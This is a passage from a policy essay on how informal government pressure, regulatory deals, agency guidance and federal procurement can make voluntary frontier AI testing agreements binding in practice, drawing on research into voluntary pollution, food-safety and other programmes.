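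An agency that couldn't send warning letters would have to go straight to punishment, which may be worse because it would be hard on a company that had made an honest mistake. This is a better defence of warnings than Wu's suggestion that a company can always call the agency's bluff, which doesn't help much here. It supports letting companies appeal against warnings rather than banning warnings.

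The size of the penalty matters too. Daniels (2012) studied what he called "regulatory nukes", sanctions so destructive that agencies hardly ever use them. Drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on threats, Daniels argued that agencies often gain more by threatening these sanctions than by imposing them. Counting only the sanctions imposed would therefore miss most of the agencies' influence.

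Bambauer's *Against Jawboning* (2015) distinguished how hard officials push from whether the law authorises them to push at all, two questions that other critics had tended to conflate. Officials may argue a case in public even on subjects over which they have no authority, and may impose penalties where their authority is clear. Bambauer objected to threats made at the edge of an official's authority or beyond it. The article is about pressure on internet companies over what their users post, where free speech is at stake. Government testers don't ask developers to remove anyone's speech, so the constitutional argument applies only partly to them, but the distinction is useful for any kind of pressure. Bambauer's *The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper* (2024) proposed that courts consider the threat, the official's authority to make it, and the official's power to carry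 it out.

*Jawboning and lawboning*, a paper from CELE, a free-expression research centre in Buenos Aires, gives a reason for caution about legislatures granting officials the authority they lack. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to manage "systemic risks", a phrase so broad that officials can present almost any demand about content as a legal duty. Their pressure is then authorised, or hard to distinguish from authorised pressure. An AI law that required developers to prevent "unacceptable risk" without defining it would have the same defect. A clear procedure for contesting demands would help companies more.

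### Soft law and secrecy

Wu's reasoning about uncertainty also supports soft law in general, because officials and companies can revise soft law quickly. Hagemann, Skees and Thierer (2018) wrote of avoiding "the fuss and mess of formal rulemaking". *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) quotes the phrase in a survey of the research on regulatory threats. Álvarez Ugarte accepts much of the case for informal methods and doesn't regard threats as bad in themselves. Legislators and regulators always talk to companies before they write rules, and companies always wonder what will happen if they ignore officials' hints.

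Álvarez Ugarte is troubled that outsiders can't see these conversations. That lets officials avoid opponents who would have blocked a formal proposal, or ask for things the law would not let them require. To find out how much stays hidden, Álvarez Ugarte went through 92 events from 2021 that a federal court had listed in *Missouri v. Biden*, a lawsuit over government pressure on social media companies. Of these, 67 were emails, meetings and calls, and 23 were public acts such as speeches and press conferences. Critics say the court misdescribed some of the exchanges, and the Supreme Court found the record unpersuasive. But the split between private and public contacts probably doesn't depend much on how one reads any particular email.

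Lobbying is hidden in the same way, as Álvarez Ugarte points out, and often takes place in the same meeting. The proposed remedy for both would require officials to record their contacts with companies and disclose those records regularly. The Knight Institute's *Trust the Process* (2023) raises a similar possibility, noting that governments and companies already have well-developed procedures for handling law-enforcement requests. A published testing agreement could partly serve the same purpose for AI, since everyone could see which requests were routine and which were not.

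Disclosure alone may not be enough. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, publicly pressured ABC over the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC temporarily took Kimmel's show off the air. In *Jawbreaking and Counterboning*, Reid (2026) regards Carr's threats as plainly unlawful but finds the legal remedies weak. Reid would require companies that carry other people's speech to refuse such demands. Politicians of both parties have objected to such pressure. According to Reason's *Bipartisan JAWBONE Act Targets Government Censorship Threats* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz compared Carr to a mafioso. Cruz's committee had earlier accused the Biden administration of pressuring social media platforms through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which now also advises on which AI models count as covered.

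### Government by deal

Wu's examples involved officials who wanted the same thing from a whole industry. Since 2025, American scholars have paid more attention to officials who negotiate with one institution at a time. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring's *Transactional Administration* (2018) had already described how the first Trump administration made policy through deals with companies as an ordinary part of governing. The practice later spread to universities. In July 2025, Columbia University accepted a long list of conditions to recover its federal funding, and the legal scholar David Pozen responded the same evening with *Regulation by Deal Comes to Higher Ed* (2025) on Balkinization.

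Pozen compared such deals with agency guidance, which critics on both left and right had already attacked for bypassing notice and comment. Guidance at least goes to everyone in a sector, doesn't formally bind them, and aims to be public and stable. A deal binds the one institution that signs it, and its terms depend on how badly that institution needs relief. Pozen accepted that regulation by deal may be justified when the government urgently needs to work with particular firms, Congress has authorised it, and there is good reason to think that unpredictable terms will make firms behave more responsibly. The bank rescues of 2007 and 2008 arguably met these conditions, but Pozen thought the dispute with the universities plainly did not.

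Pollack (2026), in *Governance by Shakedown*, describes the coercion that comes before such a deal. Officials cite some legal ground for acting against a target, use it to cause or threaten serious harm, and then offer relief in return for concessions. Ordinary law enforcement can also end in a settlement, but the investigation comes before the punishment, and the remedy is related to the violation. The further the demand strays from its stated reason, the less the episode looks like enforcement.

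Pollack's clearest case is the law firms. In early 2025, executive orders restricted five large firms' access to government buildings and suspended their security clearances. Four of the firms sued and won. The fifth, Paul Weiss, settled within a week and promised $40 million of free legal work. Eight more firms then settled before facing any order, which brought the total promised to nearly $1 billion. Officials still got most of what they wanted from threats that judges found unconstitutional, because the harm began at once and the rulings came later. Wu's point that a company can test a threat therefore holds only if the company can survive until a court rules.

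Signing an agreement with the government doesn't necessarily end its pressure. In *The Full Memo to Yale's President and General Counsel*, Mayeri and Shanor (2026) examined the University of Virginia's agreement, under which the government would close its investigations in 2028 if the university's changes satisfied it. Until then, the government could open new investigations, or end the agreement at any time for any reason and seek penalties for past conduct. The University of Pennsylvania signed early and has since faced further demands. Mayeri and Shanor wrote to dissuade Yale from signing, so they had reason to stress the worst terms, but the government's right to cancel at will leaves the university with very little it can rely on.

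Government by deal has defenders. *Columbia and Beyond*, from the National Association of Scholars, an advocacy group, points out that earlier administrations also used "technically voluntary" settlements to impose policies on universities without a statute or public comment. This is a fair charge of inconsistency against some critics, though it shows only that the practice is not new. The Ash Center's *Why I'm Excited About the White House's Proposal* rejects the terms the White House offered universities in October 2025, but favours a package of reforms that a coalition of universities would negotiate together. AI developers could also negotiate together, which would make it harder for officials to single one out and would give the most reluctant developer more say over the terms.

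As with these deals, the government negotiated the American testing agreements with one company at a time and has kept the terms private. But nothing public shows that officials punished a developer to get a testing agreement. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic in early 2026, which Pollack counts as a shakedown, was over the military's use of the company's models. The request for testing also fits the reason for it, since someone worried that a model can break into computers will want to test whether it can. A demand that a company keep its model from British testers has less to do with that concern, and a demand about its politics would have even less.

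Deals also favor companies that have access to the people who make them. In the second quarter of 2025, 1,669 lobbying reports mentioned the White House, compared with about 970 normally, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's government by deal*. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that the signing of the AI order in May 2026 fell through after David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the president that morning. The version Trump signed twelve days later gave the government a shorter period of access. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the largest developers may benefit more from this kind of discretion than from a general law, because they expect to influence how it is used and their smaller competitors can't.

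### Frontier testing under these conditions

Wu's main condition for regulation by threat is uncertainty, and frontier AI meets it about as well as any industry could. Developers often don't know what a new model can do until someone tests it, and a regulation that listed particular tests would soon be out of date. But it is fairly clear which companies build the most capable systems, and that testers need access to those systems. Wu's argument therefore supports keeping the tests flexible more than it supports letting each company decide whether to give access.

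The critics, more than Wu, make publicity a condition, and the government has met it poorly. The public learned what the White House was considering in May 2026 from press reports and a leaked draft, and the government has not published the final framework. Outsiders can't compare what officials asked of different developers. Frazier and Rozenshtein still preferred a formal voluntary framework, even one with a classified threshold, to none, arguing that without one the government would get access through back channels on terms that changed from case to case. They may well be right, but the advantage depends on officials following the framework, which is hard to check when nobody outside has read it.

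A temporary threat should lead to a rule or lapse. The American agreements have no published end date, and Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement under its framework, so the voluntary arrangement is not preparing for a rule. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe voluntary testing as the upper limit of this administration's policy, when one might have expected it to be the minimum. If that is right, Wu's argument gets weaker each year, because a lack of knowledge is a less convincing reason to avoid a rule after the US testing centre's first 40 evaluations than it was after two.

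Legal power is the hardest condition to judge, because it depends on who is making the threat. Congress could require testing, so its leaders can threaten something it has the legal power to do. The White House has a weaker legal basis, because Trump cited no statute for the order's review process, and Just Security expects courts would quickly block a compulsory version without one. Officials might still impose compulsory review and dare the companies to sue, a tactic that *The Threat of Law* describes in other industries. A company would then have to obey a legally doubtful rule, defy it and risk penalties, or pay for a long lawsuit.

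The executive branch does clearly have power as a customer. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, notes that the large developers already sell to the government and want to sell it more, and that the government also writes the purchasing rules. An agency needs no licensing law to prefer suppliers that have taken part in testing. This is a difficult case under Bambauer's three-part test. The threat may be only a line in a tender, and the government has both the authority to choose its suppliers and the power to turn one away. But Congress gave agencies that authority to buy what they need, and here they would be using it to influence what a company releases to everyone else.

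## Interview research and procurement practice: how optional guidance becomes binding

Companies may legally ignore agency guidance, but many treat it as binding. A voluntary testing agreement could also become binding in practice if developers feel unable to refuse. Legal scholars had studied the problem mostly through court cases, although very little guidance reaches a court. Nicholas Parrillo, a Yale law professor, instead interviewed people who write guidance and people who receive it.

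### Why firms follow guidance they could ignore

Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) draws on interviews with 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017. Most lasted 60 to 90 minutes, with no fixed list of questions. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, supported the study and suggested the first interviewees, who then suggested others. About a quarter of the interviewees were serving career officials, nearly half worked in industry, and about a fifth came from public-interest groups and unions. They covered eight fields of regulation, so Parrillo could compare fields where firms follow guidance closely with those where they mostly don't.

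The pressure to follow optional guidance is often strongest when a firm needs an agency's approval. A drug company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and may spend $100 million on a study before finding out whether the agency will accept it. A former senior FDA official advised applicants to "find out what FDA wants" and then "do it and don't argue". Pesticide makers are just as obedient until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers their product. Most registrations are then permanent, and an EPA official said a company can answer the agency's next request with "thanks, we're not interested".

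A delay in approval can matter as much as a refusal. Carmakers do what the EPA's emissions office asks because a competitor can get ahead while they wait for a certificate. A paper mill renewing its permit has more freedom to argue, since the old permit stays valid until the agency decides.

Firms also follow guidance to stay on good terms with officials they meet often. One agency or another examines a typical bank about once a year, and the rules are so complicated that every bank breaks a few. A bank that has followed the guidance hopes examiners will forgive its mistakes. In one case an examiner accused a bank of a violation, citing a magazine article the examiner had written, and the bank decided not to fight. Another interviewee said a bank wouldn't antagonise its regulator over a line of business worth $10 million or $20 million, but might over one worth $100 million.

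The decision whether to follow guidance often belongs to employees whose job is to get along with the agency. Drug companies have regulatory affairs departments, and many large firms have hired compliance officers since 1991, when new federal sentencing guidelines encouraged compliance programmes. Many of these employees aren't lawyers, and the difference between guidance and a rule means little to them. A company lawyer who would have contested the guidance may never hear that it caused a problem.

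Fear of punishment varies with how likely the agency is to notice noncompliance, what a fight would cost even if the company won, the chance of losing, and the penalty. Health officials can exclude a hospital from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and several hospitals closed soon after being excluded. Few providers will risk that to argue about what guidance means. Fines frighten large companies less. Drug companies have paid settlements in the billions of dollars, but these were often a manageable share of what the product had earned.

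All these pressures are weak in workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) approves nothing in advance, inspects the average employer about once a century, and imposes small fines. John Newquist, who had worked there for 29 years, said the average construction company or manufacturer followed its guidance "not at all". Large companies paid more attention, but some knew more about safety than OSHA did and were more willing to question its advice.

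Guidance also had little effect on firms that hoped to avoid the regulator altogether. The Federal Trade Commission sued about 25 fraudulent debt-settlement companies, one slow case at a time, but the rest carried on. They stopped only after the commission wrote a binding rule, which made cases much quicker to bring and win.

### Whether officials mean to coerce

Robert Anthony took a darker view in a 1992 article, the most cited on guidance. As Parrillo describes it, Anthony thought agencies often set out to bind the public through guidance while pretending to courts that it was only advice. Anthony, then a law professor at George Mason University, returned to the subject in *Unlegislated Compulsion*, a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He wrote that informal documents have "practical binding effect" whenever agencies use them to set criteria that affect people's rights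 and obligations.

Parrillo agreed that firms often have no practical choice but disagreed about the reason. Most of the pressure comes from approval requirements, inspections and penalties that Congress created, and it affects firms regardless of what officials intend. Senior officials presumably know that firms will comply. Parrillo argued that if that knowledge counted as an intent to bind, many agencies could never issue guidance.

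This answers the charge of bad faith better than the complaint about procedure. Even an honest official may choose guidance because it is quicker than a rule and will have nearly the same effect, and the public then loses its chance to comment. Parrillo saw this problem but thought it raised the separate question of whether a policy is important enough to need a formal rule. Courts once considered that question but stopped doing so decades ago.

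Parrillo's choice of interviewees may also have favoured the kinder view of officials. Of the 135 people he interviewed, 35 worked for an agency at the time and 58 had done so earlier, so 93 were current or former officials. They knew how agencies work, but may have been slow to suspect current or former colleagues of bad faith. But the former officials had moved to companies, campaign groups and other bodies that often disagree with agencies.

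### Why exceptions are rare, and what the Administrative Conference advised

Parrillo found that agencies are often reluctant to make exceptions to guidance, which helps make it binding in practice. The reasons are mostly ordinary. When an agency excuses one company, its competitors complain or ask for the same treatment, and journalists and members of Congress may suspect favouritism. Managers don't like to overrule staff they depend on. Companies worry that an appeal will annoy the official who handles their next application, so some complain anonymously through a trade association.

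Parrillo's remedy is "principled flexibility", in which the agency explains each exception in writing and then grants it to everyone in the same position. This takes staff time, which many agencies lack. Inflexibility is hardest to excuse when officials won't reconsider a policy because they are sure it is right. Officials who want to close the question should write a rule.

The Administrative Conference of the United States turned the study into Recommendation 2017-5, and in 2019 extended most of that recommendation to guidance that interprets the law. Its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2019) summarises the 2017 recommendation and gives the 2019 one in full. In these recommendations, which agencies don't have to follow, the conference advises them not to act against anyone merely for departing from guidance. It also advises them to make clear that guidance isn't binding and to give people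 a fair opportunity to argue for a different approach. The conference acknowledged that an internal appeal may cost too much to count as a fair opportunity.

Exceptions can also hurt the people a regulation protects, who are rarely present when a company asks for one. Parrillo and the conference therefore favoured consulting these people when the agency first writes the guidance. People whom a dangerous AI model might harm are similarly absent from the talks between a developer and its testers. Officials could have asked for public comments on the framework under Executive Order 14409 without revealing the tests.

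### Tillipman's three routes to compulsory testing

Unlike the FDA, the US testing centre cannot keep a product off the market. In June 2026 Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, described three ways federal purchasing could put pressure on developers instead.

Congress could pass a law about what agencies buy, as it did with Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires them to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Section 508 doesn't regulate commercial products, but it changed them because vendors found it cheaper to make every product accessible than to keep a separate version for the government. Other large customers also began to ask for the same proof of accessibility.

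The president could act without Congress, through the rules for federal purchasing. An executive order leads to instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, and agencies turn these into contract terms. Agencies have already done this with Trump's order against "woke AI". Companies must now comply with the Department of Energy's "unbiased AI" principles to win its contracts and get paid. A presidential memorandum issued days after Executive Order 14409 goes further by directing defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct that conflicts with the memorandum's AI policies.

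The least visible way for voluntary testing to become binding needs no general rule. An agency buying an AI system can make government testing a minimum condition for bidders, or it can give tested models a better score. Tillipman thinks the better score is often more powerful at first, because it changes companies' behaviour before anyone has announced a requirement. That preference may later become a minimum condition.

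Contractors then pass these terms down to their suppliers. A contractor that certifies compliance can face penalties under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, if its AI supplier's failure makes the certification false. It therefore has good reason to put the government's terms into its contract with the supplier. The Department of Energy's clause requires this at every level of subcontracting. A developer could therefore be bound by federal terms without signing a federal contract.

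Agencies have reasons to favour tested models. Few purchasing officials can judge how well a model hacks, and none wants to have bought one that causes a disaster. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help evaluate AI for USAi, a platform on which federal agencies try out and adopt AI systems. Tillipman points out that the label "covered frontier model" indicates danger, not approval, but expects that going through the process will still help a developer win contracts. A cautious buyer might avoid any model with that label, which would give developers a reason not to ask for the government's assessment.

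Pressure can also come from outside contracts. Ropes & Gray warned clients that a voluntary framework can become the standard of care once most of an industry joins, and that companies that stay out may then face informal pressure or reputational damage.

### Two frameworks that hardened

Tillipman's first precedent is FedRAMP, the government's programme for checking the security of cloud services. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set it up by memorandum in December 2011 so that agencies could reuse one security review instead of each doing their own, according to OMB's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2024). Tillipman writes that it soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government. Congress put the programme into statute in December 2022, and the statute requires OMB to issue guidance directing agencies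 to obtain an authorisation for the cloud services it covers.

FedRAMP was less optional at the start than this history suggests. OMB addressed the 2011 memorandum to agencies' chief information officers, who answer to the White House in a way that AI developers don't. HSToday's *White House Requires Federal Agencies to Follow FedRAMP for Cloud Security* called the programme "mandatory" and noted that an earlier law already required agencies to check the security of the systems they used. A vendor could stay out only by giving up federal customers. Agencies have no comparable legal duty to buy only frontier models that the government has tested.

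The other precedent is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's programme for checking that contractors protect sensitive information. Here too, part of the obligation was binding from the start. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that defence contracts already contained the security requirements, but the Pentagon could not verify that contractors met them. It announced CMMC in 2019 and issued an interim rule in 2020. According to Mondaq's *CMMC and the Future of Cybersecurity in the Defense Industrial Base*, it then suspended that version and spent years on a second, completed with rules in October 2024 and September 2025.

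The first phase began on November 10, 2025, and let contractors assess themselves. A year later, some contracts were to require an outside assessor, according to McGuireWoods' *Department of Defense Issues Final Rule on Cybersecurity Standards for Contractors* (2025). But on July 13, 2026, three weeks after Tillipman's article, the Pentagon suspended all later phases for a 60-day review while self-assessment continued, as Red River's *CMMC Final Rule* reports.

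CMMC supports part of Tillipman's argument. The programme has survived two changes of president, which most voluntary arrangements could not be expected to do. However, the Pentagon halted the outside checks, the part that most resembles frontier testing, before they became a general requirement. FedRAMP took 11 years to get from a memorandum to a statute, which is a long time in AI. Tillipman also chose two frameworks that did become binding. Estimating how often this happens would require also counting the frameworks that agencies let lapse.

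Companies could read FedRAMP's requirements, but the threshold for covered frontier models is classified. A company that lost a contract because of that threshold might be able to challenge the published terms of the tender but not the test behind them. Tillipman wants CAISI to publish the method and accredit outside assessors, and to confine the NSA's secret knowledge of threats to a confidential annex.

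### How far Parrillo's reasons apply to AI developers

An American developer needs no federal approval to release a model, so its position is closer to the paper mill's than to the carmaker's. It can keep selling its old models and launch the new one while officials are still testing. Approval matters more for federal sales, since an AI model offered as a cloud service may need FedRAMP authorisation. The pressure this creates depends on how much federal business the company has or wants. A company that earns most of its money from private customers might give up a contract rather than delay a release by a month.

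It is harder to tell how much AI developers need the government's goodwill. Banks need it because examiners will always find a violation, while AI developers have far fewer federal rules to break. But agencies also act on each other's behalf. One interviewee described a banking regulator that refused to let a bank grow until it had settled with a different agency. Likewise, the government that tests an AI developer's models is also its customer and regulates its exports. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a contract dispute, the other developers had more reason to keep officials happy. Tillipman thinks this helps explain why they welcomed the June order. But the designation can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to testing in 2024, long before that dispute.

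Very little is publicly known about who at AI companies deals with government testers. If they are mainly engineers, they may resemble the safety staff who knew more than OSHA, and defer less than a bank's compliance officers would. They have some reason to listen, since the testers have found flaws that the companies missed. The internal controls promised in the White House accord of September 2026 could also give some employees a stake in cooperating, since the people hired to run those controls would probably care about keeping the company's promises.

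Fear of enforcement is the weakest of the four reasons for now, because a developer that declines a test breaks no federal law. Procurement could change that if contracts required testing, because a developer that falsely certified it had taken part could face a fraud claim. Exclusion from federal contracts would work somewhat like exclusion from Medicare, although a developer with many private customers would survive it more easily than a hospital. The danger would be greater if those customers were federal contractors that also had to drop the developer.

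Parrillo's reassuring finding about intent is also hard to extend to voluntary testing, because it mostly concerns agencies that apply general guidance to a whole industry under laws that Congress wrote. It is weak evidence about political appointees who negotiate with one company at a time. A White House official could use a testing question in a tender to punish a critic, even if the civil servant who added it had no wish to coerce anyone.

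### What interviews cannot measure

Interviews are good for finding out why people do something but poor for finding out how often they do it. Parrillo found interviewees through referrals, which led him to well-informed people but not a representative sample, so the number who held a view doesn't reliably indicate how common it is. Some interviewees thought drug companies were right to fear that a dispute with the FDA would hurt their next application. Others, including a medical device company's chief regulatory officer, called the fear overblown. These accounts are good evidence that companies are afraid, which is enough to change their behavior, but they don't establish how often officials retaliate.

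Parrillo cites a statistical study of environmental permits in six states that found that companies with better compliance records got their permits faster. Regulators may have been rewarding goodwill, though these companies may also have submitted better applications. Haeder and Yackee (2020), in *Policies that Bind?*, reviewed survey results on 41 FDA policies, 21 of them issued as guidance, and concluded that the subject needs more quantitative research.

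A study like Parrillo's would be harder to carry out at AI companies. Parrillo could keep a banker or drug executive anonymous among thousands of others, but only a few AI companies have testing agreements, and their staff could probably guess who had spoken. Tillipman's prediction would be easier to check in federal tenders, which show when an agency begins to ask about government testing and how much weight it gives the answer.

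## Voluntary programmes in other industries: measured results and case histories

Interviews can show why companies cooperate with an agency, but not whether the cooperation makes anyone safer. Nobody has measured that for AI testing agreements, which are recent and mostly secret. Economists have measured it for voluntary pollution programmes, because American manufacturers have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release since 1987. The reports go into a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, and cover factories inside and outside the voluntary programmes, so researchers can compare the two groups.

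### Responsible Care

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested Responsible Care, a programme that the main trade association of the US chemical industry created in October 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and polls showed that the public blamed the whole industry. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing their waste but let them decide by how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

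King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for its size and line of business. Companies with dirtier plants by this measure were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. So were large and well-known companies, which have the most to lose when the industry's reputation suffers.

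Members then improved more slowly than non-members, though they may well have become cleaner, since toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. The difference between the groups is uncertain, because membership had no significant effect when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past. However, that comparison relies only on companies that joined or left after 1990, and there weren't many of them. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not bring a large benefit, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

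King and Lenox suspected that membership worked as a "smoke screen". Outsiders couldn't tell careful members from careless ones, so a careless company got the same credit as a careful one, and after an accident it could point to its membership as proof of good intentions. Brief, unpublished government tests could give AI developers similar cover.

Responsible Care did better on safety than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69%. A different statistical method gave an estimate of only 0.66, which would still save $180 million a year. One possible reason for the better safety result is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours.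 If so, AI developers would make better use of advice about attacks on their customers than of advice about biological weapons.

King and Lenox proposed that self-regulation might need "informed outsiders" who could inspect companies and punish them. From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to be certified by an outside body. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members with non-members across 821 plants, before and after the change, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found no significant average effect on accidents. An outside auditor may have little to enforce when the code sets no target. The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on outside auditors, so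 the standard they apply will matter.

Membership did bring one benefit unrelated to performance. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members had fewer planned workplace-safety inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Officials schedule these inspections in advance, regardless of recent accidents or complaints. Lighter inspection is sensible if members are safer, and given the accident results they may be. But the inspectors were relying on a programme in which companies graded themselves for most of its history.

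### Why joiners are hard to compare with everyone else

Selection bias is a problem for all these studies. Companies choose whether to join, and those that join differ from those that don't in ways that also affect the result.

Suppose dirty plants can easily cut their emissions by 30%, because they haven't yet made the cheap improvements, while clean plants can manage only 10%. If a useless programme attracts mostly dirty plants, its members will appear to improve up to three times as fast as everyone else. Similarly, a manager who cares about pollution will probably sign up, but would probably have cut emissions without the programme. The bias can also make a useful programme look bad, because a company that expects trouble with regulators may join for protection and then do less than its rivals.

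Researchers can match each member with a non-member of similar size, industry and past record, but they can't match on things they don't observe, such as how much a manager cares. They can also use a factor that makes companies more likely to join but has no other effect on the outcome. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used pressure from pollution regulators, which made companies more likely to join Responsible Care but, they argued, had no direct influence on accidents. Both methods are respectable, but this one produced the estimate of 2.99, more than four times the 0.66 from matching.

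The same problem would affect any attempt to show that AI testing works. If models from companies with testing agreements turn out to be harder to misuse than other models, the tests may be the reason. But companies that welcome government testers probably also spend more on safeguards, which could also explain the difference.

### The dispute over 33/50

In 1991 the EPA started its first voluntary programme by writing to chief executives. It asked them to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Over several rounds the agency invited about 8,100 companies. Roughly 1,300 joined, and they accounted for more than 60% of the emissions, according to *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011). A company could refuse or drop out without penalty, and no company had a target of its own.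 Members got publicity and certificates. The EPA announced that it had reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early.

The programme may not have caused much of this reduction. The baseline year was three years before the programme began, so the total included cuts that companies had already made. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, was already forcing companies to give up two of the chemicals because they damage the ozone layer, and the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 put pressure on companies to cut other releases.

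Studies that tried to separate these causes disagree. Innes and Sam linked participation to lower pollution, and also found that regulators rewarded members with less scrutiny. Vidovic and Khanna studied 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined. They compared facilities that had made their own commitment with those that hadn't, and found no effect. Bi and Khanna also used commitments by individual facilities in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (2012), but found that participants cut their releases significantly faster.

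The choice of comparison group may explain some of the disagreement. Vidovic and Khanna pointed out that an earlier version of the other study included facilities whose parent companies had never joined, which could make differences that existed anyway look like effects of the programme. Vidovic and Khanna avoided this by comparing facilities only within companies that had joined. But if head office signed the pledge and then told every factory to cut emissions, the factories in the comparison group would also have improved because of the programme, and its effect would disappear from the results.

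This programme had a numerical goal, a fixed baseline and emissions data that companies had to supply by law, yet twenty years later economists still disagreed about whether it had worked. AI testing agreements have no such goal, baseline or mandatory data. Companies' own accounts of their improvements wouldn't make up for this. Vidovic and Khanna note that researchers had found companies were selective about what they disclosed when they voluntarily reported cuts in greenhouse gases to the US government.

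### Results across several countries

Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer edited *Reality Check*, a book of case studies, and summarised its results in Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*. The cases covered seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan, with estimated effects ranging from zero to 28%. The 33/50 programme had the largest effect. The other six dealt with energy or climate, and their effects were all below 10%, typically about 5%.

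The weakest results came from programmes with neither threats nor rewards. German industry promised in 1995 to use up to 20% less fuel by 2005. Most sectors had kept the promise by 2000, which suggests it was easy to keep. Cement makers improved no faster than they had over the previous two decades. Climate Wise, an American programme, gave companies free advice on saving energy. It had little or no effect on their fuel use and slightly raised their demand for electricity, and after two years it had no detectable effect.

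Denmark offered much more. It taxed carbon dioxide emissions and refunded nearly the whole tax to energy-intensive companies that signed an efficiency agreement, and a company that broke the agreement had to repay the refund. The estimated savings were still only 2% to 8%. Morgenstern and Pizer found that programmes with larger rewards and stronger threats achieved only slightly larger cuts, whereas under the bargaining model the difference should be considerable. The incentives had a much clearer effect on how many companies took part. In Britain, where signatories paid less energy tax, agreements covered about 12,000 sites, nearly all those eligible.

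This is better news for AI testing than it was for climate policy, because one developer's tests can't replace another's. But Morgenstern and Pizer found it hard to recommend voluntary programmes where a government wants "major changes in behavior". A programme that gets every developer to hand over a model may still not persuade one of them to delay a profitable release.

Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides also found disappointing results for participants when they pooled nine earlier studies, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). Darnall said that some companies took the credit without adhering to the goals, while others met goals that were weaker than those non-members had set for themselves. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash studied Performance Track, the EPA's reward scheme, and concluded in The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs*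 (2014) that agencies should recognise the "severe limits" of such programmes.

Model testing has more in common with programmes through which an agency tries to learn about a new product it doesn't yet understand than with pollution programmes, where the agency can measure what a factory emits every day. Three programmes for new products, covering food, nanomaterials and automated vehicles, had very different results.

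### Genetically engineered plants

The FDA completed its first voluntary consultation on a genetically engineered plant in 1994. The developer can begin by meeting with the agency to discuss what data it would like to see. The developer then assesses the food's safety and submits a summary, and FDA scientists check, for example, whether the food contains a new toxin or allergen. If they find a problem, they ask for more information. When they have no more questions, the agency tells the developer so in a letter and reminds it that it remains legally responsible for the food. FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties* describes this process, which is still voluntary, and reports that developers "routinely participate". *New Plant Variety Background* counts more than 180 engineered varieties that have gone through it.

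A developer can skip the consultation without being fined, but it then takes a legal risk. Some food ingredients need FDA approval before anyone may sell them, and it isn't always obvious whether a new protein in a plant is one of them. A developer can use the consultation to find out, whereas one that guesses wrong may have an illegal product already growing in farmers' fields. The FDA also publishes an inventory of completed consultations, so a grain buyer or food company can check whether a variety is on it. Joining takes fairly little extra effort, since the developer mostly summarises work it would have to do anyway.

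In January 2001 the FDA proposed a rule that would have required developers to notify it at least 120 days before marketing such a food, but it never completed the rule and extended the voluntary system instead. In 2019 it finished its first consultation on a genome-edited plant, a soybean with more oleic acid. Under guidance from 2024, developers of genome-edited plants can choose a simpler option, a meeting with the FDA before the product goes on sale, if the food doesn't raise the kinds of safety question that call for a full consultation. The seed industry's trade association, ASTA (2026), has since written a guide to these meetings for its members.

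The FDA's voluntary food consultation programme is the best precedent for a lasting voluntary arrangement. It has kept its participants under five presidents, and it publishes its results. It does not prove that the consultations make food safer, because nearly everyone takes part, which leaves no comparison group. The FDA also asks for much less than AI testers do. It reads the developer's summary, while the US testing centre wants the model itself, often with the safeguards off.

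### Nanomaterials

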